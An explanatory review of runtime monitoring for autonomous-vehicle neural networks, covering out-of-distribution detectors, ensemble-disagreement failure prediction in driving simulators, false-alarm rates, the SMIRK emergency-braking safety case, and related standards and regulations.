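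Defenders of OOD detection can reply that it was never meant to catch ordinary errors. Zimmermann and colleagues consider its weak results on familiar images unsurprising, and note that their comparison is uneven because their monitor was trained on labelled failures and the OOD scores were not. On novel images the gap nearly closes. ViM beat the trained monitor on sketches, finding 34.1% of people against 29.5%, and nearest-neighbour distance beat it on handmade figures. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for both novel and familiar images, but its results table shows an average of 34.2% for novel ones. A failure predictor is also a trained network, and it too becomes less reliable on images unlike its training data.

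Besides the fog results, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars offers some evidence that detectors make more errors on less familiar images. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) found that an object detector's performance fell as images moved further from the training data in feature space. The support is modest because the tests were run only in the CARLA simulator, with added noise as one of the main disturbances.

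The defenders have a better argument, based more on evidence than on accuracy. If a network happens to be right about a kind of snow that its developers never tested, the developers had no grounds for relying on it. A cautious engineer might therefore want an alarm on that snow, even though it counts as a false alarm under the definition used so far. But the same argument justifies stopping for every harmless novelty, and a car that did so would rarely finish a winter journey.

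Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accept that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error and propose running separate monitors together. One checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, another checks for inputs unlike the training data, and a third checks for signs that the model is failing. Their application is an aircraft camera that finds the runway during landing, but the same division applies to roads. A map can be used to detect a street outside the design domain, an OOD score to detect a strange object, and a failure predictor to detect a crowded pavement where the model is likely to miss someone.

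Combining monitors also increases false alarms when any one of them can trigger a fallback. If three independent monitors each reject 5% of the frames that the system would have handled correctly, together they reject about 14% of them. Monitors that tend to raise false alarms on the same frames would reject fewer.

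## Ensemble disagreement as a warning of failure: tests in a driving simulator

Researchers tested the detectors described so far on individual images, where a wrong label counts as a failure even if a car would not have reacted to it. A more direct test is to let a network steer a car in a driving simulator until the car leaves the road, then check whether an uncertainty score rose in the seconds before. Much of this work uses the disagreement between several networks as the score.

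### Several networks, or one network run many times

A deep ensemble usually consists of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards nearly the same answer on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones, where their outputs tend to differ more.

If each of $N$ networks outputs a steering angle $a_n$, the car can steer by the mean angle $\bar a$, and the variance serves as the OOD score:

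$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n, \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-\bar a)^2$$

Suppose five networks output steering angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees on a dry bend, and −8, 1, 5, 10 and 17 degrees on the same bend in snow. The mean is 5 degrees both times, so the steering command is the same, but the variance rises from 0.4 to about 71.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from repeated passes of a single network, each with random parts switched off. Engineers normally switch parts off only during training, to keep the network from relying on any one of them, but here they also do it while the car drives. This avoids training several networks but needs more passes per frame. The variants share most of their weights, so they probably share more mistakes than separately trained networks do.

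### Noise and lack of knowledge

A network can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, arises when the image lacks the information needed to identify an object, as when a dark shape in heavy rain could be a pedestrian or a post. More training images of such shapes would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, arises when the training data don't cover the case, as with an overturned truck, and can be reduced with more examples.

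For a classifier, mutual information separates the two. It is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy $H$ is zero when a prediction is certain and one bit when the probability is split evenly between two classes. The table shows two ensembles, each with two members, that classify an object as "pedestrian" or "post".

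| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same in both rows. In the first, the members make fairly confident but conflicting predictions, which points to a lack of knowledge. In the second, their predictions are similar and uncertain, which points to an ambiguous image. The distinction helps in deciding which images to collect for retraining, but it is a poor guide to braking, because a car should slow down for a possible pedestrian in either case. An alarm that used only mutual information would not go off in the second case.

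The variance of the steering angles predicted by several networks has the same limitation. If each network outputs a single angle and no estimate of its own noise, the variance measures only how much the networks disagree.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

An ensemble's members can also agree and all be wrong. Write each member's output as

$$a_n = a^* + b + e_n$$

where $a^*$ is the correct angle, $b$ an error that all members share and $e_n$ an error particular to one of them. The variance depends only on the $e_n$. A shared error of 20 degrees leaves it unchanged, and adding more members doesn't help.

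Shared errors are likely because the members learn from the same data. If brake lights always came before a stop in the training data, every member may learn to wait for brake lights. The training objective can also cause shared errors. If human drivers steered 20 degrees left around an obstacle half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, the steering angle that minimises the average squared error is zero degrees, straight into the obstacle. All members will tend to learn that angle, with almost no variance between them.

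Simulator tests give a partial measure of how often this happens on the road, because they include a count of failures that came without a warning.

### 265 failures on a simulated track

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested ensembles and dropout on DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. The network only had to keep a car in its lane at 30 miles an hour in the Udacity simulator, which was made for a course on self-driving cars. The networks were trained on more than 32,000 images of driving in sunny weather.

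The failures were 265 occasions on which the car left the track, in three sets of recordings:

- extreme weather, with rain, snow or fog, some of it in the dark;
- moderate rain, snow or fog, without the strong changes in light;
- sunny driving by faulty networks, into which researchers had deliberately introduced training errors.

Grewal and colleagues set the thresholds from sunny driving alone, which required no examples of bad weather or crashes. They split a sunny drive into short windows, took the highest score in each, and fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to these scores. They then chose the threshold that only a set share of sunny windows, such as 0.1%, should exceed. Finally, they looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure.

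### SelfOracle and ThirdEye

The procedure for setting the threshold came from an earlier tool, SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019) described in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. SelfOracle uses only the camera image, and its OOD score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network trained here to reproduce sunny frames. The tool averages this error over several frames so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

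Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulations with three steering networks, three tracks and eight kinds of weather and light. The best version predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 294 (56%) with it set for 1%. On sunny drives the false-alarm rates were 4.6% and 0.2%, both below target. In changed weather they rose to 11.9% and 5.2%, partly because the car often drove safely in weather that the autoencoder flagged as unusual. A false-alarm rate measured in sunshine is therefore a poor guide to the rate in rain, when the alarm matters most.

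SelfOracle gave some warnings up to six seconds before a failure. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because their simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images looked unusual long before the car left the road.

A later tool, ThirdEye, uses information from inside the steering network. It computes a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the steering and raises an alarm when the map looks abnormal.

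### What F3 rewards, and the claim of no false alarms

Grewal and colleagues compared these methods mainly by their F3 score, which combines two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of alarms that precede a failure, and recall $R$ is the share of failures that an alarm precedes:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R}$$

The score weights recall three times as heavily as precision. A detector with 42% precision and perfect recall gets about 0.88, while one with perfect precision and 42% recall gets 0.45. Grewal and colleagues justify the weighting by how serious a missed failure is, which is reasonable for a safety alarm. But it makes a high score easy to reach. An alarm that never switched off would get 0.91 if half of the test windows preceded a failure.

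The table gives averages over the three warning times. In each cell of the middle columns, the first figure is precision and the second is recall. F3 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | F3 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%; 100% | 91%; 90% | 98%; 93% | 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42%; 100% | 96%; 92% | 100%; 95% | 92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%; 100% | 91%; 89% | 100%; 92% | 90 |
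| Dropout, 32 passes | 22%; 96% | 26%; 83% | 63%; 95% | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 72%; 95% | 44%; 84% | 65%; 57% | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 19%; 94% | 12%; 75% | 43%; 95% | 66 |

Two other versions of dropout, with 64 and 128 passes, scored 73 and 74. Extra passes did not improve its precision.

Grewal and colleagues claim in their abstract that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms", even with few members. That is true of the small ensembles on the faulty networks, and of the 50-member ensemble in extreme weather. With 5 or 10 members, precision in extreme weather was 42%, or about 138 false alarms for every 100 correct ones. SelfOracle did better there, with an F3 of 92 against 87 for the small ensembles. The further claim that ensembles beat both earlier tools in all conditions therefore holds only for 50 members, and the researchers doubt that a car could run that many.

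It is also unclear in which conditions the false alarms occurred. Grewal and colleagues say they counted them on sunny drives, but later attribute the low precision to measuring it in anomalous conditions. False alarms in sunshine would mean the threshold failed at what it was fitted to do, while alarms in snow, when the car was still driving properly, would be easier to excuse. Each row of the table also uses the threshold setting that worked best for that method on the test recordings, and a car's designer could not choose the setting that way.

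Even so, the comparison favours ensembles. Small ensembles kept a precision of at least 91% on two of the three sets, while dropout never exceeded 65% in any test. An ensemble of five networks was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, against 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes and 12.8 for SelfOracle. Ensembles in a full perception system would be slower, because each DAVE-2 network is only about 4.7 megabytes.

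### No car slowed down

Neither study carried out a fallback. Stocco and Calzana evaluated SelfOracle on recorded images, and both papers leave the response to an alarm to future work. The tests measure whether an alarm would have come before the failure, on the assumption that a useful response would follow.

The recordings also limit what the ensemble results mean. They came from earlier experiments, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, so the members seem to have scored images recorded while a different network was steering. In the tests of faulty networks, the members of a sound ensemble would then have disagreed about how to steer from the unusual positions a faulty network reached as it drifted towards the edge of the road. That disagreement could be useful for monitoring another network, but it doesn't show that a network can detect when its own predictions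 are unreliable.

Whether the warning came early enough depends on how the car responds. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 13.4 metres a second. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, short of an emergency stop, brings it to rest in 2.7 seconds and 18 metres. An alarm one second before the car leaves the road is too late to stop it, though braking would lower its speed. An alarm three seconds ahead gives it about 40 metres, which is enough. But the ensembles did worst at three seconds. In moderate weather, ensembles of five caught 97% of failures two seconds ahead and 70% three seconds ahead, while ensembles of ten caught 98% and 79%.

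### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate per decision means little to a driver or an operator until it is converted into a rate over time. A monitor that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 2,500 vehicles, all driving at once.

| False alarms per decision | One vehicle | 2,500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 an hour | 450,000 an hour |
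| 1% | 36 an hour | 90,000 an hour |
| 0.1% | 3.6 an hour | 9,000 an hour |
| 0.001% | one in about 28 hours | 90 an hour |

The ensembles in the comparison used the 0.1% setting. At that setting, a car would brake for no reason 3.6 times an hour, which would be unpleasant for passengers and might get the car hit from behind. At 0.001%, the strictest setting that Grewal and colleagues tried, a passenger would rarely notice a false alarm. But an operator who had to answer every alarm in the fleet would still get 90 false requests an hour, in addition to genuine ones, which can arrive all at once when an event such as a power failure affects a whole city.

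Nobody has shown that setting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% produces that rate. The figure comes from the far end of a fitted curve, where there are hardly any data. The fit can be loose, as in SelfOracle, where a 1% setting produced a rate of 0.2%, though that error was towards fewer false alarms. To establish a rate below 0.001% with 95% confidence, a team would need about 300,000 independent decisions with no false alarms. At one decision a second, this is 83 hours of driving, and more in practice because neighbouring seconds are not independent. Grewal and colleagues had one sunny simulation for each set. Conformal calibration sets a threshold by counting scores instead of fitting a curve, so it doesn't assume a shape for the curve, but it still needs enough data.

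### Waiting for a second alarm

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts. The table below assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per second, an 80% chance of an alarm in each of the last three seconds before a failure, and independence between alarms in different seconds.

| Rule | Time between false interventions | Failures caught | Earliest reaction before failure |
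|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 17 minutes | 99% | 3 seconds |
| Two in a row | 278 hours | 77% | 2 seconds |
| Three in a row | about 32 years | 51% | 1 second |

The gain looks enormous, but under the last rule the car has only 13.4 metres left when it begins to brake. With the same firm braking, it would still be going about 15 miles an hour when it left the road.

False alarms are not independent either. Whatever causes one, such as low sun or a wet patch, is usually still there a second later. If a second alarm followed a false one half the time, requiring two in a row would only halve the number of false interventions, while the delay would remain a full second. More frequent decisions shorten the delay, since requiring three alarms in a row at ten decisions a second adds only 0.2 seconds, but frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and produce nearly identical errors.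 Requiring repeated alarms therefore works well against brief faults, such as a single corrupted frame, but poorly when the scene stays strange.

### Using disagreement to choose the path

A car that simply stops when its ensemble raises an alarm leaves some of the ensemble's output unused. The members may disagree about most plans and still agree that one of them is acceptable. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a planner called robust imitative planning.

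Each member of their ensemble learns from recorded driving how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. It scores a candidate path $y$ by the logarithm of that likelihood, so scores nearer zero are better. The variance of the scores measures disagreement about the path. To choose a path, the planner either averages the scores or takes the worst one:

$$y_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_y \sum_k \log q_k(y), \qquad y_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y)$$

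Here $q_k(y)$ is the likelihood according to member $k$. With three members and three made-up paths, the rules can give three different answers:

| Path | Member scores | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −9, −8 | −6.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| B | −2, −2, −6 | −3.3 | −6 | 3.6 |
| C | −3, −4, −4 | −3.7 | −4 | 0.2 |

The first member alone would select A, which the other two score as very unlike expert driving. Averaging selects B. The worst-case rule selects C, which only the third member ranks highest but which no member scores below −4.

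Filos and colleagues trained the models on one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacks. The table shows the share of trips completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic member | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
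| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The method in the second row also uses an ensemble, but it rates each path by the highest score any member gives it. It did no better than the single model overall and much worse on roundabouts, so the benefit comes from taking the members' low scores into account rather than from having more networks. The gain on unusual turns is within the margin of error. Choosing cautiously does not help when all the available plans are bad, and even the best rule failed in 58% of trips on roundabouts.

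Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's disagreement, measured as variance, was a fairly useful warning signal, but the likelihood from a single model was not.

Filos and colleagues also tested a response to the warning. In a variant called AdaRIP, the car requests help from an expert when the variance passes a threshold, follows the expert's path, and learns from it. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of such demonstrations. This is closer to a tested fallback than anything in the Udacity studies, but the expert was CARLA's own autopilot, which answers immediately and knows the position of everything in the simulation. A human driver who has not been watching the road would need time to respond and would not have that complete knowledge. Filos and colleagues warn,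 too, that learning while driving can make the network lose what it learned earlier.

### Larger driving models, 2025 and 2026

DAVE-2 is very small by current standards. Newer end-to-end models take in several cameras, keep internal descriptions of other road users and the map, and output a planned path. Training five or ten of them takes a lot of compute, and researchers have recently mostly looked for a signal inside a single model that requires less compute.

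Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small monitor on the internal features of three such models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Unlike ensembles and SelfOracle, the monitor needs examples of failure, and it was trained on recorded failures in CARLA, including collisions and run red lights. With 5% false alarms, it warned of 50% of failures for DriveTransformer, 73% for UniAD and 71% for VAD within the last two seconds before they happened. These warnings came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average, which is less than the time needed to stop from 30 miles an hour in the earlier example.

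The false-alarm rate is per frame, at 20 frames a second, so a rate of 5% means an average of one false alarm every second, though in practice they would come in clusters. That is too many for a car to brake at each one. Liang and colleagues describe the rate as low, which it may be for ranking monitors. The thresholds, fixed in advance, transferred reasonably well to new routes, where they produced false-alarm rates of 2.7% to 6.4% and caught 50% to 72% of failures.

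Access to a model's inner features may not be necessary to predict its failures. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, predicted when VAD's planned path would stray far from the correct one. A monitor trained on VAD's inner features reached an AUC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. Grewal and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so part of what their ensembles detected might have been detectable from the steering commands alone.

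Two studies from 2025 went further and used the uncertainty to change what the car did. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a planner that produces 128 candidate paths for each frame. If the speeds of these paths varied too much, a simple rule made the car brake. On one CARLA benchmark, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more trips ran out of time, and the overall driving score did not improve. On an easier benchmark, the rule raised the score by 1.7%. Wintel and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same routes they used to report results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

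Despite the word "ensemble" in the title, all 128 paths come from one trained model. Their spread shows the range of actions the model has learned for such a scene. It could be wide at a familiar junction where the expert sometimes waited and sometimes went, and narrow in a strange scene that the model misinterprets.

*Centaur*, by Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest example of how much a fallback can reduce progress along a route. They tested a planner called Hydra-MDP on recordings of real traffic, scoring the path it planned for the next four seconds. When the planner's uncertainty passed a threshold, a fallback layer replaced its path with the nearest of 20 generally safe ones. They tried four measures of uncertainty, all taken from this single planner. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7 out of 100, but the score for progress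 fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2.

If the frames that kept their original path made normal progress, the fallback must have replaced the path in about 85% of frames or more. A looser threshold would presumably have reduced progress less and prevented fewer collisions. Instead of using the fallback, Sima and colleagues prefer to reduce the planner's uncertainty by adjusting its weights while the car drives. One version of their method reached a collision score of 99.3 with progress almost unchanged at 85.7. However, the adjustment is designed to increase confidence and has no access to the correct path. If the planner were confidently wrong, there would be little uncertainty to reduce, and nothing would trigger an alarm.

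## An out-of-distribution detector in the safety case of an emergency braking system

The simulator studies measured how often an alarm came before a failure, but a manufacturer also has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough with the detector installed. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete argument of this kind for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Complete arguments are rarely public, and the researchers found industry partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

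### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component. They then gather evidence that the component meets those requirements. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the developer has to keep it valid afterwards, because the environment changes during the system's life.

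SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for components that use machine learning. AMLAS has six stages and calls for 34 documents and datasets, including requirements, test results and a log of expected errors. The argument is a tree whose top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain (ODD). Narrower claims support the top claim, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence.

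The ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### From the vehicle to the detector

At the vehicle level, SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis identifies two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

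Each danger leads to a requirement on the pedestrian recognition component:

- It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds.
- It must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. This is the task of the OOD detector, which the project calls a safety cage.

The component must meet numerical limits. For example, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

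The radar finds an object and estimates the time to collision. If that is below four seconds, a YOLOv5 object detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the OOD detector checks whether the object looks like the training data, and simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

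The OOD detector is an autoencoder, as in SelfOracle, and does not use the Mahalanobis distance. It raises an alarm when the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single strange object hardly altered the score. They therefore switched to the contents of YOLOv5's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. Even then, the autoencoder could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects less than 10 metres away. Beyond that distance, a single alarm makes the system treat the object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

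### What the detector caught and what it cost

The simulator had eight human figures and five plain shapes. Three of the figures and the cylinder went into the development data. An internal test used the sphere, the cone and two more figures. For the final verification, engineers from a separate company used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

In each cell of the last two columns, the first figure is for YOLOv5 alone and the second is for YOLOv5 with the OOD detector.

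| Measure | Limit | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0%; 95.9% | 96.1%; 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28%; 0.31% | 0.18%; 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42%; 0.012% | 0.21%; 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.21%; 0.24% | 0.13%; 2.3% |

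SMIRK easily met its limit on false positives in both tests with the OOD detector, but would have failed both without it. No plain shape was accepted as a pedestrian. The remaining false positives were pedestrians whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right anyway.

The detector removed far more correct boxes in the verification than in the internal test. Within 80 metres, it removed 431 false boxes and 20 correct ones in the internal test. In the verification it removed 307 false boxes and 2,762 correct ones, or nine real pedestrian detections for every false one. The increase from 20 to 2,762 came from changing the people in the images. These are counts of camera frames from a dataset in which 97% of the images contain a pedestrian, so the ratio would be different on a road where other objects are more common.

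Of the correct detections that the detector rejected, 2,546 (92%) were of the construction worker, 203 were of the child and 13 were of the businesswoman. The worker's figure comes from the results for men, since he is the only man in the verification data. The development data contained only a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, so the worker probably did look unfamiliar. But he was inside the ODD, which explicitly includes road workers, and YOLOv5 had recognised him.

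All of these rejections happened within 50 metres. The paper does not list the worker's close-range images separately, but every figure walked through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show him. On that assumption, the system missed him in 8% to 9% of close-range frames, above the 7% limit. SMIRK still passed because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. But another requirement is that the component identify pedestrians regardless of appearance. Borg and colleagues name children as the most troublesome group, which fits the results for YOLOv5 on its own, but with the OOD detector on, the results inside the ODD were worse for the worker than for children.

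The results in the last row of the table use a failure limit of 3%, but the written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, which would allow failures in only 1% of sequences. One of the two numbers may be a misprint. YOLOv5 alone meets both limits, but the system with the OOD detector fails in 2.3% of sequences and so meets only the 3% limit.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape, and repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In the original 25 scenarios it avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car.

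These tests are encouraging but few. Even if the 26 runs with shapes had been random samples of what the car could meet, a perfect result would show only, with 95% confidence, that ghost braking happens in less than about 11% of cases. The construction worker appeared in four of the original scenarios. The detector rejected about 4% of the correct detections of him over all distances, so a few runs could easily miss the problem.

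### Why a false alarm costs more here

When SMIRK's detector raises an alarm, the system does not brake and leaves control to the driver. In a driverless car, an alarm would more likely make the vehicle slow down or stop. Each kind of error, a false alarm or a missed one, therefore has nearly opposite effects in the two systems.

| | SMIRK | Driverless car that stops on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Fails to brake for a real pedestrian | Stops or slows for no reason |
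| Missed alarm | Brakes hard for a harmless object | Drives on with a wrong picture of the road |

Whether lowering an OOD threshold is cautious depends on what the vehicle does after the alarm. A developer of a driverless car might lower the threshold to be cautious and accept more stops, but in SMIRK a lower threshold makes the car ignore more people.

Whether SMIRK's choice is reasonable depends on how likely a rejected object is to be a person. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian is ten times as bad as ghost braking. If $p$ is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, braking is the better choice when

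$$10p > 1-p$$

that is, when $p$ exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. An OOD score does not provide $p$. It measures how strange the object looks, and a strange object that YOLOv5 has labelled as a person may well be one.

The radar has already detected something on a collision course, and hitting a cube or a large animal could be dangerous too. Borg and colleagues assume that other systems in the car handle such objects.

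Safety then depends on the driver. The UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, make the same distinction: assistance systems support a driver who remains in control, while an automated driving system must manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD. In a car without a driver, SMIRK's response to an alarm would not be a fallback. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in 2.6 seconds. A driver who was already watching the pedestrian could brake in that time, but one waiting for the system to act might not.

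### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, and fits neural networks poorly. Henriksson notes that its part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk, and that about two-thirds of those that apply to the most serious hazards either don't work for machine learning or need adapting. One such technique is to corrupt a value on purpose and check whether the software still works. Changing one weight among millions is a poor test of how robust a network is, and nobody can test every combination.

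ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. An example is a network that runs exactly as built but misses a pedestrian. The standard requires developers to identify hazardous scenarios and their causes, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the result against the known scenarios. They must also search for hazardous scenarios not yet listed, and estimate whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

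OOD detection is well suited to that last task because an unfamiliar input is often a scenario missing from the list. The standard sets the goal but, according to Borg and colleagues, leaves each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers following it set safety requirements for the AI components, manage their data and testing accordingly, and assemble an assurance argument. While it was still in preparation, Henriksson complained that neither it nor ISO 21448 explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. He expressed these measures as limits on risk and coverage, as in his tests on street images.

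### What the law requires at the edge of the ODD

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The system must detect when the driver needs to take over, for instance because the car is about to leave its operational design domain, and signal the driver to do so. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a stop.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for vehicles without a driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

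Manufacturers will have to present a safety case under the new rules. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this approach in a companion text, a Global Technical Regulation, is a structured argument from evidence instead of a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. SMIRK's 34 items are thus an early, small-scale example of what regulators will receive.

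The new UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for roughly what J3016 calls the minimal risk condition. According to draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or exactly where it should stop. The vehicle should normally be fully stopped with its parking brake on. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and that the text does not define an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). As under J3016, a stop in a live lane could therefore count as a successful fallback.

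*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last amended in March 2026, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It requires the system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD) and to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can no longer stay within them.

Under its earlier deployment rules, California asked manufacturers to explain how a vehicle would react outside its ODD, for example by handing over to a driver or reaching a minimal risk condition. The state revised its rules on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, most applicants for a deployment permit must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. Regulators can also withdraw a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's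 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that this phrase is undefined. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, manufacturers must also report more about system failures and immobilised vehicles, and the state can restrict where, how fast and in what weather autonomous vehicles drive.

Regulation 157, the EU rules and California's rules do not require a statistical OOD detector, and the published summaries of the new UN rules do not mention one. These rules all require a vehicle to recognise its operating limits and respond safely. A developer can meet much of this requirement with a map, a rain sensor, a clock and hardware checks.

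SMIRK's whole-image autoencoder, which responded to nightfall and heavy fog, was closer to what these laws require, but Borg and colleagues dropped it because it could not reject plain shapes. The version they kept checks only one object at a time, so it may not raise an alarm when the car drives into the dark. It can also raise one for an unusual pedestrian when every legal condition of the ODD is met.

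### Evidence for the vehicle, and evidence for the detector

There are good reasons to include an OOD detector in a safety case even where no law requires one. Every claim in SMIRK's safety case holds only inside the ODD. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues more generally that a safety case limited to an ODD is valid only if the vehicle has ways of staying within it. Tests before release cannot show whether the assumptions behind them will still hold years later. A detector that records unfamiliar inputs can reveal that those assumptions no longer hold. Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to include such monitoring and a plan for responding to its alerts.

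SMIRK's detector cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 in images that neither network had seen in training, and engineers from outside the development team checked the result. This is stronger evidence than a high AUC on a public benchmark because it concerns a named hazard and a limit set in advance.

The objection is that the detector, an autoencoder, is itself a trained network. It was trained on the same three human figures as YOLOv5, so its training data has the same gaps. Anyone who doubts YOLOv5 on unfamiliar pedestrians has much the same reason to doubt the autoencoder, and a third network added to check the second would be open to the same doubt.

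SMIRK's requirements make this harder to see. The detector must reject *false* detections that do not resemble the training data, but an autoencoder measures only the resemblance, so it cannot distinguish the construction worker from a false detection. The tree of claims supports this requirement with the design of the safety cage itself, which shows that a mechanism exists, not how well it works. The test results give some evidence of how well it works, but all of the strange objects in them are plain geometric shapes, in a simulator where objects appear only when a script places them. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their negative examples.

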